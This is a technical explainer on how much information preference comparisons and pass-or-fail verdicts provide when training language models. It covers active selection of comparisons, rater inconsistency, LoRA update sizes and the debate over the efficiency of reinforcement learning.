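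Errors don't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people who rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### When the same person repeats the same mistake

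Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer works only if the errors are independent. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies comparisons that give the same result every time they are repeated.

Suppose the editor has a 25% chance of misremembering each rule and gives the same answer every time. Asking about a rule 27 times then reveals no more than asking once. All 20 direct questions together reveal at most 3.8 bits, and the assistant gets her whole list right only about once in 315 attempts. If the assistant mistakes the repeats for independent evidence, then after 27 identical answers it will put the odds in favour of that answer at more than seven trillion to one, although the true odds are three to one.

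Asking different questions helps if the editor's errors on them are independent. The 170 questions about groups of rules would still work if she made independent mistakes on a quarter of them, even if she would repeat each mistake if asked again, because the assistant asks each question only once. They would not help if she misremembered rule 7, since that mistake would affect every group containing the rule. Showing her a draft might help, because she could notice that a sentence looks wrong even if she had forgotten the rule.

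Asking someone to confirm an answer right after they give it may be an especially weak check. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one on the explanation page. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

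Waiting a few days before repeating a question gives a better test, but it detects only mistakes that the person doesn't make both times. A second judge can also reveal mistakes that one person makes consistently, but not mistakes that all judges share. If people agree with themselves much more often than with one another, repeating questions to the same person will add little, and the learner should ask someone else.

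Sometimes a person may have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. More ratings would give a steadier average, but it might not correspond to anything the person wants.

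## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

When the editor compares two drafts, her pick depends on how much she minds each broken rule. Suppose each of the 20 rules has a weight of zero or more, and a draft's score starts at zero and drops by a rule's weight each time the draft breaks that rule. If draft A breaks rule 3 twice and draft B breaks rule 7 once, she prefers A when rule 7 weighs more than twice as much as rule 3.

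Doubling every weight would not change which drafts the editor prefers, so if she makes no mistakes, her choices can reveal only the proportions between the weights. We can picture the 20 weights as an arrow in a space of 20 dimensions, where the arrow's direction is what we want to learn. Each comparison divides the possible directions into those that favour draft A and those that favour draft B.

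### How the number grows with dimension and accuracy

Suppose the assistant must estimate the true direction to within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Because no weight is negative, only about a millionth of all directions are possible. Any single guess is that close to at most about one part in 10^14 of the possible directions, so by the counting bound the assistant needs at least 47 comparisons. Halving the angle raises this minimum by 19. In general, the minimum grows roughly as (d − 1) log₂(1/e) for d weights and an angle of e. If the differences between drafts point in every direction equally often, an error of 0.1 radians puts about 3% of pairs in the wrong order.

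For most sets of weights, a simple method gets this close with about twice as many comparisons. The assistant first finds the heaviest rule, which takes 19 comparisons between drafts with one break each, and then measures the other rules against it. To measure rule 7, it shows her a draft that breaks rule 7 sixteen times and one that breaks the heaviest rule eight times. Her pick shows whether rule 7 weighs more than half as much as the heaviest rule, and three more comparisons narrow the ratio to a range 1/16 wide. The total is 19 + 19 × 4, or 95 comparisons. With randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons grows as d/e, where e is now the share of pairs put in the wrong order. For 20 weights and an e of 3%, that is roughly 600 comparisons.

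Precision takes far more comparisons when the editor makes mistakes at the rates given by the Bradley-Terry formula. If two drafts' scores differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time, and the majority of 11 independent picks is right about 95% of the time. If the scores differ by 0.1, she picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, and the same reliability takes about 1,080 picks, roughly 100 times as many for a gap one tenth as large.

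The same square law applies when the assistant estimates all the weights together. Even with the best choice of pairs, the standard error of the least certain score gap is at least about 2√(d/n) after n comparisons. Reducing it to e therefore takes at least

n = 4d / e²

comparisons, which is 8,000 for 20 weights and an error of 0.1. Halving the error now multiplies the number by four, instead of adding 19. In return, her mistakes reveal something that perfect answers would hide. Because she errs less often when the gap is large, her error rate shows the overall size of the weights as well as their proportions.

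Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, an open language model. With one weight per feature, the formula gives about 66,000 comparisons for an error of 0.5 and 1.6 million for an error of 0.1. The roughly one million pairs in the Tülu 3 recipe fall between these two figures.

### Ranking many items from a few comparisons

The savings from choosing pairs well are largest when the learner wants a complete ranking. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats n items with d known features each as points in d-dimensional space. The person has an ideal point in this space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Comparing two items shows which side of the boundary midway between them contains the ideal point. Scores that are weighted sums of features, like the editor's, also fit this model.

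Suppose the editor ranks 100 articles. If any order is possible, the counting bound is 525 comparisons. If her ranking depends on only two features, such as length and formality, the boundaries between pairs of articles divide the plane into about 12 million regions, each corresponding to one ranking, and the bound falls to 24. In general, with n articles and d features, the number of possible rankings grows like n^(2d), so the bound is about 2d log₂ n.

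Jamieson and Nowak's method comes within a constant factor of this on average:

1. Put the items in random order and start with the first.
2. Take the next item and go through the items already ranked, one at a time.
3. Ask the person to compare two items only if her earlier answers leave the result open. Otherwise, work out the result from those answers.
4. Repeat until every item has a place.

The learner can infer the answers to most comparisons from earlier ones. Once it has ranked k items, it knows which of roughly k^(2d) regions contains the ideal point. The boundary between a new item and an old one passes through only about k^(2d−2) of those regions, so the chance that it passes through the region containing the ideal point is on the order of d/k². The new item has k possible comparisons, so ranking it takes about d/k questions. Summed over all n items, the total is on the order of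 d log n. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 features, the method never needed more than twice as many questions as the lower bound.

Randomly chosen pairs do badly for the same reason. The learner could already have worked out most of the answers, while the ranking depends on the few boundaries that surround the ideal point. At least d boundaries enclose each region, and a random selection has to include all those around the ideal point. With 100 items and 20 features, the learner needs about 4,780 of the 4,950 pairs for even a 50% chance of determining the ranking.

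But a reward model can usually tolerate some pairs in the wrong order, so the ranking need not be exact. Jamieson and Nowak also show that if a learner correctly ranks m randomly chosen items, any full ranking that agrees with them misorders only about d/m² of all pairs, up to a constant factor. Comparing every pair among those m items takes about m²/2 questions. Getting the misordered fraction down to e therefore takes on the order of d/e questions without selecting them, the same rate as for the editor's weights. Choosing the questions well still helps, but by a factor of perhaps six or seven in her case.

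The d log n result also holds only on average. Even with two features, some arrangements of items put the ideal point in a region with n − 1 sides, and the learner has to check every side. This resembles the narrow ranges of article lengths, where no question split the candidates well.

Jamieson and Nowak extended the method to people who make mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the learner repeats each open question and takes the majority answer. If the person always repeats the same mistake, the learner asks them to compare both items with others that may rank between them. If the person prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A over B.

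They tested this version on human judgments of how similar 100 audio recordings were to one another. With two features per recording, it used 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings conflicted with 31% of the judgments. A two-feature model fitted to the whole dataset still conflicted with 23%. Most of the error therefore came from judgments that were inconsistent or that two features couldn't express, and better questions would not have removed it.

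### Reducing overall uncertainty or settling doubtful pairs

For a reward model with many weights, finding the pair that best divides the remaining possibilities is usually impractical. Developers can instead use methods from *experimental design*, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take. After some answers, the plausible weights form a region around the best estimate. *D-optimal* design chooses comparisons that shrink this region's volume as much as possible. *G-optimal* design aims to reduce the largest uncertainty about the score gap between the two options in any available pair.

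Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that both aims overlook the fact that a reward model that ranks responses needs to know which response in each pair is better, but not exactly how much better. Suppose the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, for one pair of drafts and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. G-optimal design favours the first pair because its gap is less certain. But that gap is between 1 and 5, so the assistant already knows which draft the editor prefers. The gap for the second pair is between −0.3 and 0.7, so the editor might prefer either draft.

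Their objective divides each pair's uncertainty by its gap. If the learner divides its questions among the pairs in proportions λ, the objective is

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs z of u(z, λ)² / g(z)²,

where g(z) is the true score gap and u(z, λ)² is the variance of its estimate, scaled to a single question. The best proportions make the worst ratio as small as possible, so pairs with small gaps get more precise estimates.

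The learner doesn't know the true gaps, so Zhao and Jun's main method approaches these proportions in stages:

1. Use a G-optimal design to get a rough first estimate of the weights.
2. Drop every pair whose preferred response is already clear.
3. Choose new questions to reduce the uncertainty about the remaining pairs, demanding twice the precision in each round.
4. When no pairs remain, ask all the questions from these rounds again and fit the final reward model to the new answers.

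The last step roughly doubles the number of labels. It is included because the proof's margin of error holds only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions.

Zhao and Jun proved that, with high probability, this method puts every pair in the right order. It needs at most on the order of ρ* labels, multiplied by logarithmic factors, plus further terms that include the labels used for the first estimate. Those further terms can be very large. For 20 weights, 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the first stage alone gives more than 11 million labels. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun used a practical version that starts with five labels per weight.

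Their lower bound comes from finding an alternative set of weights that reverses the preference in at least one pair but changes the probabilities of the judge's answers as little as possible. Any reliable learner has to ask enough questions to tell these weights from the true ones. If no score gap is larger than 3, the number of questions is at least 0.36ρ* times a factor that depends on the permitted chance of failure. The main term of the upper bound is therefore close to the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. If gaps can be as large as 5, the coefficient in the lower bound falls from 0.36 to 0.05.

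They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which asks about the pair whose uncertainty minus estimated gap is largest. In the example with two pairs of drafts, this difference is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the learner asks about the second pair.

This rule saves the most comparisons when only a few pairs are hard. Suppose each of 20 pairs tests a different weight, 19 of them have a gap of 1, and one has a gap of 0.1. A G-optimal learner asks about all 20 almost equally often, so it needs about 20 × 1,080, or 21,600, comparisons before the hard pair is 95% reliable. A learner that drops each pair once it is clear needs about 19 × 11 + 1,080, or 1,300. Dropping pairs would save nothing if all 20 gaps were 0.1. Zhao and Jun proved the general version, in which the number of comparisons falls from d/ε² to d + 1/ε² when one pair has a gap of ε, ignoring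 logarithmic factors.

In this example, more than 80% of the judgments in the shorter total compare two drafts that the editor considers almost equally good. Ranking those two in the wrong order would do little harm. A developer who cares about the quality of the chosen response rather than the order of every pair could set a minimum gap and ignore any smaller ones.

### Zhao and Jun's experiments

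Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on the HH-RLHF preferences. They used a small language model, Gemma 2, to turn each response into a list of features, kept those features fixed and trained only the final layer of weights. The learner chose pairs in batches of 50, and Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared the rule with five others: random selection, D-optimal design, picking the pair with the widest uncertainty, picking the pair closest to a tie, and going through the pairs in random order and taking the first doubtful one.

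The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, because in this form it did not use the answers it received. Picking the pair closest to a tie lagged at first and later almost caught up. In a second test, each reward model chose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The greedy rule again did best on average, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

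One test of the staged method used artificial data with 100 pairs and 15 weights. Sixty pairs had large gaps, and the other 40 had small gaps that all depended on the same combination of weights. At about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, the staged method had settled more pairs than any alternative. Picking near-ties did far worse than every other method because it kept selecting the 40 hard pairs, whose labels gave little information about the other weights.

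All these tests compare methods at equal numbers of labels. They show that the learner can get a better reward model from that number of labels, but not how many fewer labels a developer would need to reach a given quality.

### When a good response is learnable

A learner can sometimes choose good responses without working out the judge's whole standard. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) asked when this is possible. In their setting, every response is either acceptable or not, and a language model produces an acceptable one with probability at least γ. The model generates k responses to each training prompt, and the judge marks the acceptable ones. The learner then sees k responses to a new prompt and must pick an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − ε.

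Their answer depends on the *alignment dimension* of the candidate set. Take d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and different pairs may share a prompt. There are 2^d ways to choose a winner in every pair. The candidate set *shatters* the pairs if, for each of these ways, some candidate accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that the set can shatter.

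For the editor who approves a draft only if it breaks no rule that is on, the dimension is at least 10. The assistant can pair a draft that breaks only rule 1 with one that breaks only rule 2, then do the same for rules 3 and 4, up to rules 19 and 20. Any combination of winners is possible, because either rule in each pair could be on while the other is off. The dimension is at most 20, because a dimension of d requires a different candidate for each of 2^d combinations of winners, and there are only 2^20 candidates.

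Hanneke and colleagues proved that learning is possible in their sense exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. If it is, the learner trains a comparator that predicts which of two responses is acceptable when only one is. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of responses and chooses the one with the most wins. If the comparator makes no mistakes on such pairs and there are B unacceptable responses, each acceptable response beats all B of them. An unacceptable response can beat at most the other B − 1, so the winner must be acceptable.

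This takes on the order of (k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) training prompts, leaving out further logarithmic factors, where δ is the permitted chance that training fails. The number of responses per prompt, k, must be at least about (1/γ) ln(2/ε), so that at least one is likely to be acceptable. If half of the assistant's drafts are acceptable and it may fail 10% of the time, it needs six drafts per article. With a dimension d of 10, the term (k²/ε)d alone comes to 3,600 articles, before constants and logarithmic factors.

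The lower bound comes from a case in which all the model's responses come from the shattered pairs. With m training prompts, the judge's marks reveal the winners of at most mk pairs. If d is at least 4mk², all k responses to a new prompt come from unseen pairs at least three quarters of the time, and any choice among them is a coin toss. For some targets, the learner's error rate is therefore at least one in eight, with probability at least 2/7. If the dimension is infinite, this bound on the error holds for any number of training prompts. In the editor's case, the lower bound on the data needed is less than one article, so it gives no useful minimum. The theorem is more useful for determining whether learning is possible than for estimating how much data it takes.

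The dimension can be zero even when the judge's standard is impossible to learn. Suppose an editor always accepts a plain headline, but whether she accepts a playful one varies unpredictably between articles. The assistant can never learn which playful headlines she likes, but it can choose the plain headline whenever one is available. If the only option is a playful headline, and at least one option must be acceptable, it can choose that one. A reward model that wrongly approved playful headlines could do worse, even if it fit all the training data.

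These results cover accept-or-reject marks. Hanneke and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge only compares responses whose quality varies by degree, as is usual in RLHF.

### Fixed features, a realisable reward and one judge

Most of these bounds assume that the features stay fixed. Zhao and Jun kept them fixed by freezing the language model, but Liu and colleagues note that developers often train the whole reward model, so the features change as it learns. A pair that looked informative under the old features may then be redundant.

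The bounds also assume that the reward is *realisable*, meaning some candidate matches the judge's real standard. Suppose breaking rule 3 or rule 7 alone lowers a draft's score by one point, but breaking both lowers it by four. No pair of weights can express this. The assistant will learn a weight of 1 for each rule if it mostly compares drafts with one break, and weights that add up to 4 if it mostly compares drafts that break both rules with drafts that break neither. More answers make either estimate more precise, but the choice of questions determines which estimate the assistant gets. Active selection can increase the error by concentrating on unusual pairs, so a developer should test the reward model on a separate random sample of pairs.

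Finally, the bounds assume that all the answers reflect a single standard. Suppose two editors answer equally often and hold opposite views of rule 7, each picking her favoured draft 73% of the time. Their combined answers split evenly, so the fitted weight for rule 7 is zero. A learner that selects pairs with uncertain outcomes would keep choosing pairs that test rule 7, although more answers from the same two editors could never settle it. Recording who gave each answer would reveal the disagreement.

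### Active and random selection in language models

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest gain. The team trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on comparisons between its own responses. For each prompt, the model generated 16 responses, and the learner chose two for the judge to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model did as well as one trained by offline RLHF on 200,000.

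Their learner adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values. Each network predicts how likely the judge is to prefer one response to the other, and the learner asks about the pair for which these predictions vary most. This distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that can produce the same average prediction. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance, the responses are probably about equally good, and the judge's answer will be nearly random. If half of them predict 95% and the other half 5%, the average is also 50%, but the answer provides about 0.71 bits of information about which half is right.

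In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would show how the judge read the comment.

The tenfold saving comes from continual updating as well as selection. The more efficient learner kept updating its language model and reward model as answers arrived, while the offline learner collected all its comparisons from the original model. Asghari and colleagues also projected a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data. A larger reward model simulated the human choices using the Bradley-Terry formula and also evaluated the final results, so all the choices followed one consistent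 standard, with independent errors.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selection by updating the model during training in both conditions. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The active learner picked prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the scores implied by the model's own probabilities. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting version in harmlessness tests, averaged over three runs, for two of the AI judges.

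| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Active selection did help prevent some training runs from collapsing. When Gemma-2B trained with a weaker judge called Beaver, random selection reduced its average score on standard tests by 9.6 percentage points, with large differences between runs. Active selection left the score almost unchanged. The win rate alone could hide such failures. In one example, the model ended up giving only empty responses, yet Beaver preferred them to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time.

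These results are evidence against one selection rule more than against active selection in general. A large difference in implied scores means that the model already gives one response a high probability of winning, so if the model is right, the answer adds little information. Asghari and colleagues' rule instead selects comparisons on which predictions disagree. The experiments also differ in model size, training method and judge, so they can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the rule. A direct test would compare both rules with random selection in the same online system, with people as judges.

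Random pairs can also do well against selection rules that don't try to measure uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), training on random pairs raised a language model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for pairs chosen by the rule from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Random pairs were slightly worse for training a reward model, which improved by 27.8 points, compared with 28.7 under UltraFeedback's rule.

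*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes a way to select difficult pairs from comparisons that have already been judged. It uses the gap between the scores that a model implicitly gives to the preferred and rejected responses. This worked better than other selection methods for training both reward models and language models. But the gap can't be calculated without knowing which response the judge preferred, so the method reduces the amount of training, not the number of judgments.

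Theoretical guarantees for learners that generate their own responses are also improving. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that earlier bounds on total loss could grow exponentially with some properties of the problem, and gives a method whose total loss grows only polynomially with those properties.

Whether active selection is worthwhile also depends on how much time or money each judgment takes. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge answers almost for free. If each comparison took an expert several minutes, a rule that saved even one comparison per cycle could make up for the extra computing time.

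## Training a language model on pass or fail

In mathematics and programming, a program can often judge whether a language model's attempt passes or fails. Training on these judgments makes the model more likely to produce attempts that pass. The model may write thousands of words for each judgment, so it gets very little information per word written. This kind of training has still made language models much better at reasoning.

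### What one graded attempt can teach

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the model's attempt is correct. The verdict on one attempt carries at most h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. Showing the model the right answer instead provides log₂(1/p) bits, if the model had assigned that answer probability p.

| Pass rate | Verdict on one attempt | Right answer shown |
|---|---|---|
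| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

If a model passes 1% of the time, a pass carries 6.6 bits of information, as much as seeing the right answer, because the model has just written it. A failure carries only 0.014 bits, because it rules out an answer that was probably wrong anyway. There are 99 failures for every pass, so the average judgment carries 0.08 bits.

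Training algorithms also give a rare pass much more weight than a failure. In a simple version of the widely used GRPO method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If one of 32 attempts passes, its advantage is 31/32, while each failure gets −1/32. If all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a pass rate of 1%, all 32 attempts fail 72% of the time.

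Verdicts also carry little information when the model nearly always passes. A finer scale does not prevent this. A mark from 1 to 10 can carry at most about 3.3 bits, according to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), but marks cannot distinguish between responses if every response earns the top mark.

### The price of not seeing the right answer

Suppose the editor's assistant has to file each article under one of the magazine's ten sections. When it picks the wrong one, the editor could name the right section or just say no. If she names it, the assistant makes at most one mistake on that article. If she only says no, and the assistant has no idea which sections are more likely, it makes 4.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right one.

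Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues proved in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) that with k possible labels, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the expected number of mistakes by at most a constant times k, compared with being told the correct label. This holds for any candidate set, but the learner has to make some of its choices at random. For a learner that follows a fixed rule, the factor may be k log k. The result answers a question that Daniely and Halbertal studied in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013), where the main example is an advertiser who finds out only whether a user clicked the ad shown.

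Over a long run, the price can almost disappear. In *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that labels photographs from a collection with more than 10,000 possible labels, while a human rater says only whether each label is right. They count the mistakes that the learner makes beyond those of the best candidate. With M candidates, k labels and T photographs, the best achievable number is on the order of whichever is smaller:

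M + √T or √(kT log M).

If the rater gave the correct label each time, the number of extra mistakes would be about √T. For 10,000 possible labels and a million photographs (T), ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with 1,000 candidates makes about 2,000 extra mistakes when told only right or wrong, and 1,000 when shown the correct labels. With a million candidates, right-or-wrong feedback leads to about 100,000. So a learner that starts with few serious candidates loses little by getting only a yes or no.

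### One verdict on many decisions

A long attempt contains many decisions, and a single verdict doesn't show which mattered. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot folding clothes. Anyone can check whether the clothes end up properly folded, but it is hard to score each movement.

They showed that a learner can learn from one yes or no per attempt if the chance of success depends on known features of the attempt through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. Over N attempts, its total shortfall against the best strategy grows no faster than √N, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. One term in their bound is proportional to √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the success probabilities p that the learner might face. If every attempt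 had an even chance, κ would be 4. If some had a 1% chance, κ would be about 101, which would make that term about five times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest when verdicts are easy to predict, which is also when each verdict provides the fewest bits of information.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) worked out how many attempts a learner needs if it can learn only from a stored set. If each attempt has H steps and its score is the sum of hidden rewards for the steps, getting within ε of the best total takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts. Seeing the reward for every step would reduce that number by a factor of H. Comparisons between two attempts work about as well as a score for each.

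A learner needs far more attempts when an attempt passes only if every step is right. Ren and Xie proved that it may then need on the order of 2^H attempts for H steps, which is about a million for 20 steps. Even a two-step task can require too many attempts if each step involves a complicated choice. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem with d unknown weights in which the number of attempts needed to learn from the final outcome grows exponentially with d. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² attempts are enough.

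A pass or fail verdict on a long attempt teaches very little to a model that starts with no idea which steps are right. If an attempt has 20 steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right half the time, it passes about once in a million attempts. If it already gets each step right 95% of the time, it passes 36% of the time, and each verdict gives it 0.94 bits of information. Language models can learn from single verdicts on long attempts largely because they start closer to the 95% case.

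### How small an update can be

If verdicts carry so few bits, the change that training on them makes to the model should take little space to store. Developers can limit the size of the change with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its *rank* is their width. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

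*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested how many trainable parameters such training needs. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the verdicts carried at most about 320,000 bits. If every problem had a pass rate of 10%, the limit would be about 150,000. A rank-1 correction, which has about three million parameters for this model, matched the accuracy of training all the weights, to within the randomness of the results.

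Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written examples, needs more capacity. The low-rank corrections in that test fell behind once the dataset held more information than they could store. Text typically carries about one bit per token, where a token is a word or part of a word, so 10,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would hold about 10 million bits.

The one-bit limit has a short proof. Each update is a direction multiplied by the attempt's advantage. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so only the advantage can carry new information about what the judge rewards. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. Thinking Machines notes that the limit applies to *policy gradient* methods such as GRPO, and that other algorithms might learn more from each attempt, for instance by learning to predict what happens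 during it.

Three million parameters have room for far more than 320,000 bits, so this experiment could not show how small the update can be. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W already has its largest effects. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many layers can share these numbers, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

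Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, before training. Training on pass or fail verdicts raised its score to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised training reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match those scores. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, which produced 90,000 verdicts. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the final update can hold at most one bit for every 430 verdicts.

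How much the model improved is less certain than the size of the update. In a second experiment, with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues took the baseline and full-training scores from another team's work. By those scores, the model already gets 88.2% on GSM8K before training, so training 13 parameters adds less than four points. The gains are larger on harder tests.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
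|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training, and 196 achieved 87%.

The result also depends on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. They also found that larger models need smaller updates. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters for less than a day on one graphics processor. They found that success depended critically on both the size of the correction and the starting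 model.

An update of a few hundred bits is too small to memorise thousands of training problems, so good results on those problems are likely to carry over to new ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this idea into mathematical guarantees.

### The dispute over efficiency

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that training on verdicts uses computing power very inefficiently. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the text supplies the right answer for every token. Each token carries up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 towards the end. In pass-or-fail training, the model may write 10,000 tokens to get a single bit, or a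 million on a long software task. Ord estimates that pass-or-fail training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than pretraining.

Low pass rates make this worse. Suppose each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computing. A model that improves from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 100% then spends three fifths of its training below 1%, where each verdict carries less than about 0.08 of a bit. The updates are also erratic, because most groups of attempts contain no pass and the occasional pass causes a large change.

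Ord stresses that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does.

The main reply to the efficiency argument builds on this point. A million tokens from the magazine's back issues carry roughly a million bits, but nearly all of them concern the articles' subjects rather than the house rules. A verdict on a draft carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the editor approves. Morris and colleagues explain their results similarly. A written example doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model in supervised training has to learn them all. Over many graded attempts, the features that matter correlate with passing, and the effects of the others cancel out. According to the reply,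 a few such bits are enough because pretraining has already supplied most of what the task needs.

The two arguments are compatible. Ord's calculation is a good reason not to expect verdicts to teach a model a new language or a large body of facts. It doesn't show that a narrow change will be slow, because such a change may need only a few hundred bits. The reply explains how a narrow change can be fast, but that explanation applies only if the model is already close to the wanted behaviour.

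Ord attributes the success of this training to the depth it produces in the tasks developers choose, though he thinks it brings fewer of the unplanned abilities that came from pretraining. The evidence partly supports him. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Supervised training on 40,000 maths solutions harmed other abilities more, although it supplied far more bits. This suggests that pretraining produces broad abilities because its text is varied, and that more bits about one subject would not replace that variety.

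### What the starting model contributes

In statistical terms, pretraining gives the model a prior over behaviours, and the verdicts update it. Cheng and colleagues make this precise in a simplified model of training, in which the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. After long training with a very weak penalty for change, the model keeps only the strategies that the training problems support best, in their original proportions, and it never gains a strategy that started with zero probability. For example, if it starts by using strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C work, it ends up using B 75% of the time and C 25%.

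Their experiments mostly fit this account. In 16 responses to each of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. Training usually raised the share of problems that the language model solved on its first attempt, but often lowered the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In the simplified model, the second share can fall when training removes the only strategies that work on certain problems.

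One exception was a planning task called BoxNet, where the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Another was in the comparison of strategies, where 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, so many of these strategies may have been rare rather than new.

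A model's accuracy before pass-or-fail training poorly predicts how much it can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the OLMo language model from different stages of its early training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same pass-or-fail training, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

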